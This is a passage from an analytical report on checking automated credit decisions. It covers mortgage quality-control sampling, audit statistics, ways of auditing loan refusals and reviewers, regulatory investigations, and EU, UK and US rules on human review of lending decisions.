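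Its method is still useful because a lender can change one fact in an application and rerun the model, and do this thousands of times. But a human reviewer shown both versions may remember the first. The test finds only discrimination that depends on the changed fact, so it would miss a noisy credit score. To detect that, the lender needs repayment data, ideally including some from people it would normally refuse. Adding a reviewer does not replace either check, since participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased model about as often as a fair one.

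### Faster mortgages and hasty business loans

Some applicants can also wait longer than others. In survey data that Bhutta and colleagues examined, Black mortgage borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays. They were also 4 to 5 points more likely to have postponed the closing, the day the loan is completed. Overall, 16% of borrowers postponed it. The survey covered only people who obtained a mortgage, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

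Some of this waiting may bring no benefit. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) compared technology-based mortgage lenders with others in American data from 2010 to 2016. The technology-based lenders processed comparable applications about 20% faster, without higher default rates, and coped better when demand surged. A 20% reduction would save ten days on a 50-day application, whereas automating the credit decision saved the car lender described earlier half a day. The larger saving is plausible because these mortgage lenders had reorganised the whole process, not just the credit decision. For the same reason, their default rates do not show what would happen if a lender removed a human check and changed nothing else.

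Bedayo, Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Screening and Loan Origination Time*, used Spain's credit register to measure the time between a firm's application and the loan. Banks lent faster during booms, especially to riskier firms, and faster loans defaulted more often. The link between speed and default also appeared when the researchers used differences in timing connected with holidays, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because firms in trouble pressed for quick answers. They interpret short origination times as a sign of weaker screening.

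The two results are compatible if the American lenders saved time on handling documents while the Spanish banks saved time on judging borrowers. Neither study recorded how long anyone spent reading a file, so this is an inference.

### Hours of work and days of waiting

Suppose three banks review the same business loan application. At the first, an analyst spends two hours on the file, but the decision takes ten days because the file sits in a queue. The second bank has more staff, so it answers in five days with the same two hours of analysis. The third also answers in five days, but its analyst spends only 30 minutes on the file. A study that measured total time would group the second and third banks together, although only the third spends less time examining the file. If the study then found that those two banks had a higher average default rate than the first, the difference could easily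 be attributed to the shorter wait, even if the third bank's shorter examination caused it.

Pressure can even move the two kinds of time in opposite directions. When applications rise and a bank hires nobody, its managers can keep the queue short by having analysts spend less time on each file. Applicants notice no delay and the bank's usual measure of service stays the same, but the detection rate may fall. Bedayo and colleagues identify limited capacity as one reason for their results, which fits this account.

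Some waiting does buy information even though nobody is reading the file. If an analyst has asked an employer to confirm the car buyer's job, the two days before the employer replies are part of the check. A lender should therefore record four periods separately:

- time before a reviewer opens the file
- time a reviewer spends working on it
- time spent waiting for outside evidence
- time between the decision and the notice or payout

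Cutting the first and last periods should not affect the reviewer's accuracy. Before cutting either of the other periods, the lender should test whether reviewers would then catch fewer errors.

### How many applicants leave

There appears to be no reliable published figure for the share of applicants who abandon a loan because a human review delays it. Bhutta and colleagues excluded withdrawn and incomplete applications from their main data. They compared mortgage applications with earlier credit checks and found that people with low credit scores were less likely to go on to apply, but lenders may have discouraged them for reasons unrelated to delay. Berg's mortgage records, discussed earlier, also can't be used to separate the effect of delay from other differences between applicants.

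An ordinary withdrawal rate would not show how waiting affects applicants' decisions to withdraw. If an applicant withdraws on the fifth day of a review that would have taken 20, the lender's records show an application that lasted five days. If many people do this, withdrawn applications will look shorter than completed ones, as though waiting made applicants more likely to stay. Difficult files can make waiting look more harmful than it is, because they take longer and may also fail for other reasons.

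A lender could measure how delay affects withdrawals by moving a random half of its referred applications to the front of the queue, reviewing both halves in the same way, and comparing how many applicants withdraw. If 20% normally withdraw, the lender would need about 2,900 applications in each half to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points.

Even a difference that small would affect the cost comparison. If the lender makes $500 on each approved applicant, the $15 cost of delay assumed earlier is equivalent to losing 3% of approved applicants. If the pause drove away 10%, the cost would be $50, and the error rate at which a pause breaks even would rise from 3.7% to about 5.4%.

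Delay may also change which borrowers remain. Suppose 5 of 100 approved applicants would default, and 10 of the other 95 accept a rival lender's offer while they wait. The default rate among those who remain rises from 5% to 5.6%, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. Applicants without another offer are more likely to stay, so a low withdrawal rate is poor evidence that a delay does little harm.

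## File audits and investigations after the decision

An audit after the decision avoids the withdrawals that a pause can cause, and it lets the auditor examine many months of decisions together. Its findings depend on which files she reads, how many she reads, and whether she recognises the mistakes in them. American mortgage lending is a useful example because the same lenders check some loans before paying out and others afterwards, under published rules.

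### Mortgage checks before funding and after closing

Fannie Mae, which wants the mortgages it buys to meet its criteria, requires lenders to check a sample of loans every month before closing, early enough for their staff to correct mistakes (*D1-2-01, Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process*, 2026). The sample must include loans from each of the lender's production channels, and the reviewer must have had no part in originating, processing or underwriting the loan. In a full-file review, the reviewer checks the data entered into the underwriting software, the income calculation, the borrower's job and savings, the appraisal, the mortgage insurance and whether the borrower will live in the home. The lender can add shorter reviews of a single element, such as income.

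None of the checks on this list requires the reviewer to judge whether the software weighed the facts correctly. Mortgage quality control is therefore good at catching wrong inputs, missing documents and broken rules, but it would miss a model that slightly overestimated the risk of lending to seasonal workers.

The lender now decides how many loans to check before funding. Previously, Fannie Mae's *D1-2-01, Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2023) set a monthly minimum of 10% of the previous month's loans or 750 loans, whichever was less. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026) dropped this minimum in April, after feedback from lenders, and made the new rules mandatory for reviews from July 1. Fannie Mae can still impose a minimum on a lender if its sample is too small or misses the lender's risks.

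The rules for review after closing are stricter. Fannie Mae's *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders to review a random sample of loans, which they use to calculate their defect rate, and a second sample of risky loans, including those that default soon after closing.

| | Before funding | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Monthly, based on risk; random files optional | Monthly, with both a random and a targeted sample |
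| Minimum size | None fixed | 10% of loans at random, or a statistical sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision |
| Deadline | In time to correct the loan before closing | Whole cycle within 90 days from the month of payout |
| If the loan breaks the rules | Correct it or do not close | Report it to Fannie Mae |

Fannie Mae's *D1-1-01, Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* (2025) requires lenders to report an ineligible loan within 30 days of confirming that it was ineligible. The April 2026 announcement lists changes to that chapter, but none to this deadline. Fannie Mae can then demand that the lender buy back the loan or compensate it for its loss, according to the mortgage trade-press article *Brief Refinance Shift Tests Mortgage Lenders' Compliance Controls* (NMP, 2026). These remedies protect the buyer of the loan, but a borrower who can't afford the payments still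 owes the money, even after a buyback.

When reviews reveal a trend, the lender must also write a plan to correct it. Since April, the plan no longer has to name the root cause or the people responsible. That seems a step backwards, because much of the value of reviewing a loan after the decision comes from fixing the process for later applicants.

Some mistakes are much easier to fix before closing, as an example from Fannie Mae (2023) shows. A lender overlooked a $25 monthly homeowners' association fee that raised the borrower's debt payments from 49.84% of income to 50.16% and put the loan outside the permitted range. Before closing, the borrower might have fixed this by paying off a small card balance or borrowing slightly less, but the mistake left the lender with an ineligible loan once it had closed.

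### How often reviewers find defects

There appears to be no industry-wide defect rate for checks before funding. For checks after closing, the best-known figures come from ACES Quality Management, which sells quality control software to lenders. The company counts a defect as critical if it would make the loan uninsurable or ineligible for sale. Its *Q4 2025 ACES Mortgage QC Industry Trends* (2026) reports that 1.50% of the loans reviewed for 2025 had at least one critical defect, almost the same as the year before. NMP reports that the rate rose from 1.38% in the last quarter of 2025 to 1.71% in the first quarter of 2026.

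The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) oversees the mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration insures. According to HUD's *Quarterly Loan Review Summary* (2025), government reviewers completed 61,751 loan reviews in 2023 and 2024. They initially found material defects in 66% of the loans, and 9% still had them when the reviews ended.

Much of the gap between HUD's two figures comes from what happens after the first review. Fannie Mae (2022) explains the difference between gross and net rates with a sample of 100 loans, five of which have a significant defect, for a gross rate of 5%. If the lender resolves three of the defects before the final report, the net rate is 2%. HUD rated 35,110 of its loans "mitigated", so most of the files that failed at first eventually passed. Another 5,378 ended in indemnification, in which the lender agrees to cover the government's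 loss.

ACES reports net defects, so its 1.5% should be compared with HUD's 9%. Even that comparison is loose, because ACES's clients choose which files to review, HUD does not explain in its summary how it chose the loans, and the two define defects differently. A lender deciding whether to check loans earlier should also look at its gross rate, because the net rate leaves out problems that somebody had to fix after closing. But many gross defects may be missing papers for sound loans, so they should not all count as wrongful approvals.

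The low net rate helps explain why lenders check a sample instead of every loan. Suppose a full-file review costs $300 and catches half of the critical defects, which affect 1.5% of loans. Reviewers would then catch one defect in every 133 files, so checking every loan would pay for itself only if each defect caught would have cost about $40,000. Few defects seem to cost the lender that much. Milliman (2026), a consultancy, estimates that lenders will eventually have to buy back only about 0.185% of the loans they sell to Fannie Mae, or roughly one for every eight critical defects at ACES's rate. If buybacks were the only cost, each would have to cost the lender about $320,000 to justify checking every loan. A loss that large is implausible for most mortgages, because the lender gets the loan back and can resell it at a discount. This comparison combines different groups of loans and leaves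 out the borrower's losses, but the conclusion would hold even if either rate were fairly far off.

A mortgage lender could run a simpler version of the three-group experiment suggested earlier. It would review a random selection of loans before funding, then compare their defect rate after closing with that of the other loans. Because critical defects are rare, the lender would need about 3,100 loans in each group to detect a fall in the critical defect rate from 1.5% to 0.75%. The auditors who check the loans after closing should not know which ones were reviewed before funding.

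### What a sample can detect

If a share *p* of files is wrong and the auditor reads *n* of them at random, the chance that she reads at least one bad file is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 1% of files contain an error, an auditor who reads 299 randomly chosen files has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those errors. If she recognises only half of the errors she sees, she can detect errors in only 0.5% of files, and she needs to read twice as many to have the same chance of finding one.

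| Share of files that are wrong | Files needed if she recognises every error | Files needed if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

By the same arithmetic, if the auditor finds no errors in 299 files, the lender can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, or below 2% if she misses half of the errors, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

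These numbers hardly depend on how many loans the lender makes, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. So a rule that fixes the sample at 10% gives large lenders far more information than small ones. A lender with 50 loans a month reads five files a month, or 60 a year. If 1.5% of its loans are wrong, it has a 40% chance of finding none of them in a year. At the same error rate, a lender with 5,000 loans a month reads 500 files and would usually find several wrong loans every month.

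Fannie Mae's statistical option reduces the work for large lenders. By the usual formula, a lender that expects a defect rate of 1.5% needs only about 142 files to estimate it to within two percentage points. If that sample covers six months, a lender making 1,000 loans a month reads 142 files instead of 600. But if two of the 142 files are defective, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The sample would reveal a severe drop in quality, but it could not reliably distinguish an ordinary lender from one with three times the defect rate.

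An auditor needs more files to measure an error rate than to find a single error. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 files, and comparing two groups takes more. If the lender makes mistakes on 1% of one group's files and 2% of another's, the auditor needs about 2,300 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the second group makes up a tenth of applicants, a simple random sample would need about 23,000 files to include 2,300 of theirs, so the auditor should sample each group separately.

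A targeted sample finds more mistakes for the same effort but gives a misleading error rate for the lender's loans as a whole. Suppose 15 of a lender's 1,000 loans contain mistakes, and nine of those 15 came from a broker who supplied 200 loans. An auditor who reads 50 of the broker's files will find about two with mistakes, while 50 files chosen at random would usually contain one or none. If she applied the broker's rate of 4.5% to all 1,000 loans, she would overstate the number of mistaken loans threefold. This is a good reason for Fannie Mae to require both targeted and random samples.

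Some errors share a cause, which makes them much easier to find than their rarity suggests. ACES's Nick Volpe told NMP that a fault in a calculation, or in how data enters the software, can produce findings across a lender's whole loan portfolio. In the first quarter of 2026, legal and compliance defects, most of which reviewers find by testing calculations, made up 26% of all critical defects. Once an auditor finds one error with a shared cause, the lender can search for the rest by computer instead of estimating how many there are.

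### How to audit refusals

Fannie Mae's samples contain only loans, so they leave out applicants whom the lender wrongly refused. To find wrongful denials, the lender has to audit refusals separately. It can't use repayment to tell which refusals were mistakes, because it never sees whether the refused applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

The most direct method is fresh underwriting, in which an experienced underwriter reviews a random sample of refused files without seeing the score or the original decision. The auditor should mix in some approved files, because an underwriter who knows that every file was refused may look for reasons to reverse or defend the refusals.

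Suppose the first underwriter would have approved 32 of 400 refused applicants. Some of these 32 may reflect her own taste, so a second underwriter rereads their files, again mixed with others, and agrees on 20. Two people have then independently judged 20 refusals, or 5%, to be wrong. If 14 of the 20 contain a specific mistake, such as a misread payslip, those 14 are much stronger evidence than the six where the underwriters only disagreed with the model. The lender can also contact all 20 applicants, which it couldn't do with only an estimated error rate.

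Fresh underwriting can show whether a refusal followed the lender's criteria, but not whether those criteria are fair. In a matched comparison, the auditor pairs applicants from different groups who have nearly the same income, debts and credit history, and checks whether they received the same decision. American bank examiners similarly compare refused applicants from one group with approved applicants from another who were no better qualified.

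Suppose an auditor matches 300 women with 300 similar men. In 260 pairs, both applicants received the same decision. In 28 pairs only the man received a loan, and in 12 only the woman did. If sex made no difference, those 40 pairs should divide about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven in fewer than 2% of audits. The auditor should then read the 28 files for facts that the matching missed, such as an unverified job. She must also choose the pairs by a fixed rule, because anyone searching through thousands of applications can find a few pairs that seem to show bias against either sex.

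A matched comparison can't detect a mistake that the lender makes equally for everyone, and neither method shows whether refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, the lender can grant a small number of loans at random to people it would normally refuse. Suppose it approves 300 applicants whose estimated default risk is just above its cutoff of 16.7%, and 36 of them default. The observed default rate is 12% and the true rate is probably between 8% and 16%, so the cutoff was too strict for this group. With the earlier profit and loss figures, the lender would earn $84,000 from the test. If 75 had defaulted, it would have lost $150,000, though smaller loans would reduce the possible loss. As in the earlier test of reviewers' refusals, the lender should leave out anyone who clearly could not afford the payments. The result applies only to people near the cutoff and is little guide to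 how someone with an estimated risk of 50% would repay.

Lenders that assign files to reviewers at random can learn something similar without making extra loans. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 80 of every 100 applicants and eight of them default, while a strict reviewer approves 60 and three default. Because their applicants were alike on average, the lenient reviewer's 20 extra approvals account for about five extra defaults, a default rate of 25%. The strict reviewer was right to refuse most of that group, at least for the lender's profits. This estimate assumes that the lenient reviewer would also approve nearly everyone the strict one does, which the lender can check by giving both of them some of the same files.

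### When staff expect a later check

The audits described so far change decisions only after somebody has found a mistake. They might also make reviewers more careful from the start. Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini tested a related idea in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), using records of a large American bank's lending to small and medium-sized firms in Argentina from the late 1990s to 2001. Loan officers reported on their borrowers' prospects, and the bank used these reports to decide how much to lend. The study concerns people's reports, not a scoring model's decisions.

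The bank routinely moved officers to new borrowers, typically after about three years. An officer near the end of that period knew a successor would soon take over the file and might expose any bad news she had left out. Hertzberg and colleagues found that officers who expected to rotate wrote more accurate reports containing more bad news, and that the policy made the bank's lending respond more strongly to officers' reports. They argue that officers reported more bad news because admitting a problem hurt their careers less than having a successor reveal it.

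Officers also know more about a firm after three years, which could make their reports more accurate. But fear of exposure would make the reports more negative, which knowledge alone would not obviously do. The greater accuracy also suggests that officers were not simply protecting themselves by being negative about every firm.

Rotation is a much stronger deterrent than an ordinary audit. Suppose an officer's penalty for admitting a problem is a quarter of her penalty if someone else exposes it. She is better off admitting it only if she thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%. A successor who takes over the loan will probably find the problem, but an auditor who reads one file in ten probably won't open that file. For audits to deter careless review, a lender may therefore need to audit more of the decisions where officers are tempted to conceal problems, such as large loans approved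 near the end of a sales period.

The successor also had a personal reason to search carefully, since she could be blamed for any problem she failed to report. An auditor without that incentive may be less thorough. The threat of an audit does not affect a scoring model, so in automated lending the study's lesson applies to the people who review and maintain the model.

### Auditing the reviewers

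Auditors also make mistakes. Fannie Mae's *D1-1-03, Lender Quality Control Reporting* (2026) requires a lender that outsources its quality control to report the results of its own review of 10% of the outside company's work. The lender must give the concurrence rate, which is how often it agreed with the company, and list the discrepancies.

The concurrence rate, like a reviewer's rate of agreement with a model, can be high even when no one has checked the files. If 1.5% of loans have a critical defect, a company that passed every file without opening it would agree with a perfect auditor 98.5% of the time. The discrepancies are more informative, but a lender that rechecks ten files a month will find no critical defects in most months.

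An override log lets the lender examine reviewers more efficiently. For each referred file, the log should record the model's version and recommendation, the reviewer's decision, reason and evidence, and the times she opened and closed the file. If a reviewer closes 40 files in 20 minutes, or enters the same sentence as her reason every time, the lender has reason to suspect, without rereading the files, that she is accepting the model's recommendations without properly reviewing them.

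The log alone does not show which errors a reviewer missed, because it records each one as an ordinary agreement with the model. The lender therefore has to audit some of the agreements as well as the overrides. Suppose a reviewer handled 1,000 files and overrode the model on 30. An auditor rereads all 30 and finds that 18 of the overrides were right. The auditor then rereads a random 200 of the other 970 files and finds four errors, which suggests that the reviewer missed about 19 in all. The reviewer's estimated detection rate is 18 out of 37, or about 48%. Because this estimate depends on only four missed errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 77%.

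Planted test files give a more precise answer, since the lender knows how many errors it has put in. Airports do the same when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test screeners. A lender could take an old application, change the names, and record two weeks' pay as a month's. It would then put the file in the queue with the model's recommendation for the altered data. It also needs to plant files without errors, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override the model. The lender's software has to stop all test files from triggering a payout, a letter or a credit bureau search.

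Testing individual reviewers this way is slow. The lender needs about 90 planted errors per reviewer to distinguish one who catches 50% of errors from one who catches 70%. If 2% of a reviewer's 40 daily files contain a planted error, reaching 90 takes more than five months. A team of ten would see 90 in a little over two weeks, so planted files are better suited to testing a team, a new screen or a type of error than to ranking employees.

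Planting errors makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more alert, as in short experiments. That could be a benefit while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate would then overstate how many errors reviewers catch after it stops. Because someone has to invent each planted error, the test can't show how well reviewers catch faults that nobody at the lender has thought of, so the lender still needs to audit ordinary files for those.

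### Three investigations by public authorities

Outside authorities can examine decisions even later. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the bank's credit decisions and analysed data on nearly 400,000 people from the state who applied between the card's launch that year and the complaints.

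The department published its report in March 2021, about 16 months after the complaints, and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes, and lawful factors such as credit scores, income and existing debts explained the disputed decisions. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for instance if only one of them holds the accounts. But the department criticised the customer service and the lack of transparency, which had left people unable to understand their results.

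The size of the investigation makes the finding fairly strong. If half of the applicants were women, a review of that many files could detect a difference in approval rates of about half a percentage point. However, comparing people with similar credit scores can't show whether the scores are equally accurate for women and men. Because the department found no violation, applicants received no compensation from the case. Hansson said the bank had raised his wife's limit soon after he complained, so for her an individual objection worked much faster than the investigation.

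Massachusetts reached a different result with Earnest, a student loan company. In July 2025, the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement over the company's underwriting, including its use of AI models. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects. One model used the average default rate of an applicant's college in refinancing decisions, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. The company settled, so no court decided whether these allegations were true.

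An auditor would have needed different methods for the two practices. She could have found the green card rule by reading the list of automatic refusals, without opening a single application. The effect of the college variable would have been almost impossible to see in one file, but she could have measured it by changing the college in thousands of old applications and rerunning the model. Both practices applied over a period of time, so the earliest applicants had waited longest between decision and settlement. Earnest agreed to pay the state and to improve its testing and controls. The settlement does not appear to have promised refused applicants a new decision.

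In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company that it did not name. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company failed to give them adequate reasons when they asked. The authority reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures. It does not appear to have published the dates of the refusals, so the time between them and the fine is unknown.

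The fine was for breaches of the customers' rights, and does not mean that each of them should have received a card. The money went to public funds, and the authority announced no compensation or fresh decisions for the applicants. The company could have helped them more easily, because it knew who they were and each had already written to ask what had gone wrong. A person who read those letters and reopened the files could have corrected any wrongful refusals within days.

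## What the law requires before and after a credit decision

Credit law in Europe and the United States generally lets software make the decision and gives the applicant a remedy afterwards, such as the explanation the Hamburg customers had a right to after the company refused them. Some rules still give a lender reason to have a person decide first, and others apply only if no person made the decision.

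| Rule | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Bans decisions by software alone, with exceptions | Human intervention and a right to contest | Applies since May 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Requires a credit assessment, which software may perform | Explanation and human review on request | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
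| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee and stop the system | People must be able to reverse its output | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Bans automated decisions mainly where they use sensitive data | Human intervention and a right to contest | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Notice and a right to opt out | An appeal to a person can replace the opt-out | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
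| US adverse action rules | No human review | Specific reasons for a refusal | In force |
| US model-risk guidance | Suggests testing and validation | Suggests monitoring | Not binding; issued in April 2026 |
| OCC examiner framework | Suggests more oversight for riskier uses | Suggests ways to repair harm | Not binding; issued in November 2026 |

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant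 obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22's ban on decisions made by software alone does not apply if an employee really makes the lending decision. Otherwise, the lender needs one of the exceptions and usually has to offer a review afterwards. Article 22 requires human review before a decision takes effect only where no exception is available.

The European data protection authorities consider automation "necessary" for a contract only if no less intrusive method would work as well, so a lender with 10,000 applications a day has a stronger case than one with 50. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

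In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on decisions that simply follow a credit bureau's score (SCHUFA, case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and its general method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

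The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might get no explanation, because the bureau could refuse on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the lender would not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

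The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A bank that refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores resembles the banks in the case. American mortgage underwriters, who approved about 40% of the applications that their software did not recommend, fit that description less easily. But reviewers can also agree with a score often because they are careful and the score is accurate. To check whether they are relying on the score, a lender could show them one of two similarly accurate scores at random, as in the university admissions experiment described earlier. If the choice of score rarely changes their decisions, they are not drawing strongly on it.

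This gives lenders an awkward incentive, because Article 22 is less likely to apply when staff ignore an accurate score than when they follow it, even though ignoring it may lead to worse decisions. The legal question is how much the score influenced the decision, and a lender can reduce that influence without making its decisions more accurate.

The court strengthened the later remedy in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had actually used her personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the assessment contains trade secrets, a court or authority can examine them and decide how much the customer may see.

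### Human review on request in the EU

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a more specific right to human review. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 that are not secured on a home, and binds lenders through national laws. Before signing the contract, a lender must assess whether the applicant can repay, but software may do the assessment.

If the assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can request human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her credit, it must tell her without delay. Where relevant, it must also tell her that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a human assessment.

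The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in Article 22. Suppose an employee reads a model's estimate and the car buyer's bank statements, then refuses her the loan. The lender could argue that Article 22 does not apply because the decision was not solely automated. The directive would still apply because the assessment involved automated processing, so the buyer could ask a second person to look at the payslip that the software had misread.

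The directive therefore requires review after the decision, and only for applicants who ask for it. A lender can send an automatic refusal at once and still comply. It can also meet the duty early by having someone check every refusal before sending it, but the applicant would still have the right to give her view and have the decision reviewed.

The AI Act mainly regulates how companies design and operate AI systems. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the lender that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,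 training, authority and support.

These duties do not require a person to take part in every loan decision. A lender could satisfy Article 14 with a monitor who watches the system and can switch it off, if that is adequate for the risk. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters could have required a similar pause for credit decisions, but did not.

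An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Some lending software may be exempt from these duties because the act's preamble excludes systems that only apply rules written by people. The traffic-light systems in German banks may be among them. Article 22 and the Consumer Credit Directive contain no such exclusion, so an applicant refused under a fixed rule can still use her rights under both.

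### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with the looser Articles 22A to 22D. A company can now generally make significant decisions by software alone, as long as it tells people about the decisions and lets them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

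This moves British law further towards review after the decision. A lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the loan contract. The act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

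California's privacy regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contain a more detailed definition. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
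- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that uses such technology for lending must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A person would decide an opted-out application from the start, so the regulations in effect let applicants request a pause. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the decision. Lenders would probably prefer this, since only people unhappy with the result would appeal.

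The regulations may apply to little consumer lending, so their definition is more useful to most lenders as a model than as a legal requirement. California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, which includes much of what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan. The regulations could matter more to sole traders who borrow for their businesses, because the federal act covers only loans for personal, family or household purposes.

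### Reasons for refusal in the United States

US federal law requires a lender to explain a refusal, whether a person or software made the decision. The rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally give a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must state the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

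If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau and disclose the score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of her report and dispute any mistakes. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate.

These rules work well for some errors and badly for others. Suppose the bureau merged the car buyer's file with another woman's, which showed several missed payments. The notice mentions late payments, so the buyer orders her report, sees the other woman's accounts and disputes them. If the lender's software misread her payslip instead, the notice may say only that her income was too low for the loan. It need not state the figure the lender used, so she may never suspect the mistake.

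Even if she finds the mistake, these laws do not entitle her to have a person at the lender reconsider the application. She can complain, apply again or go to another lender. The 30-day limit allows time for synchronous review but does not require it.

### Guidance for American banks

In April 2026, three American bank supervisors (the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC) replaced model guidance that dated largely from 2011. According to the OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, and is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

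The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both new and rapidly changing. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical theory. It therefore covers a gradient-boosting model that estimates default risk, but not a language model that reads the loan file and recommends a decision. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

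The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November by giving its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the US government's recently adopted term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. According to a footnote, it is more applicable to generative and agentic AI because the principles in the April guidance apply to other models. An examiner would therefore still look mainly to the April guidance for most of the scoring models discussed so far.

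The framework's main principle is that controls could increase with the harm an AI agent's failure or misuse would cause. The OCC suggests that uses with serious consequences may warrant less autonomy and more direct human oversight, even when the technology is simple. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The framework illustrates this with four tiers, which the law firm Crowell & Moring sets out in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

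| Tier | Typical use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Acts directly with high impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Real-time credit decisions |
| High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision, with a person on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting |
| Moderate | Supports a decision, with a person in the loop; reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| Low | Takes no direct action and exposes no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools |

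The OCC's framework places real-time credit decisions in its top tier, but this does not require a bank to pause them. It has no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Banks are not expected to use the framework to assess themselves.

Some of the factors used to set the tiers correspond roughly to terms in the earlier formulas. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by another law firm, lists the consequences of a decision (*L*) and whether the bank can reverse it (*r*). It also lists customer impact, so a bank that follows it would count some of the harm to a refused applicant. But the list does not include the reviewer's accuracy, so a use could look safer because a person checks it, even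 if her overrides did more harm than good.

Under the framework, just clicking "approve" does not count as real oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which draws on a law firm's analysis. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's phrase for this, "a nominal click", and advise banks to make sure that human roles do not shrink to it. They also note that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight worked.

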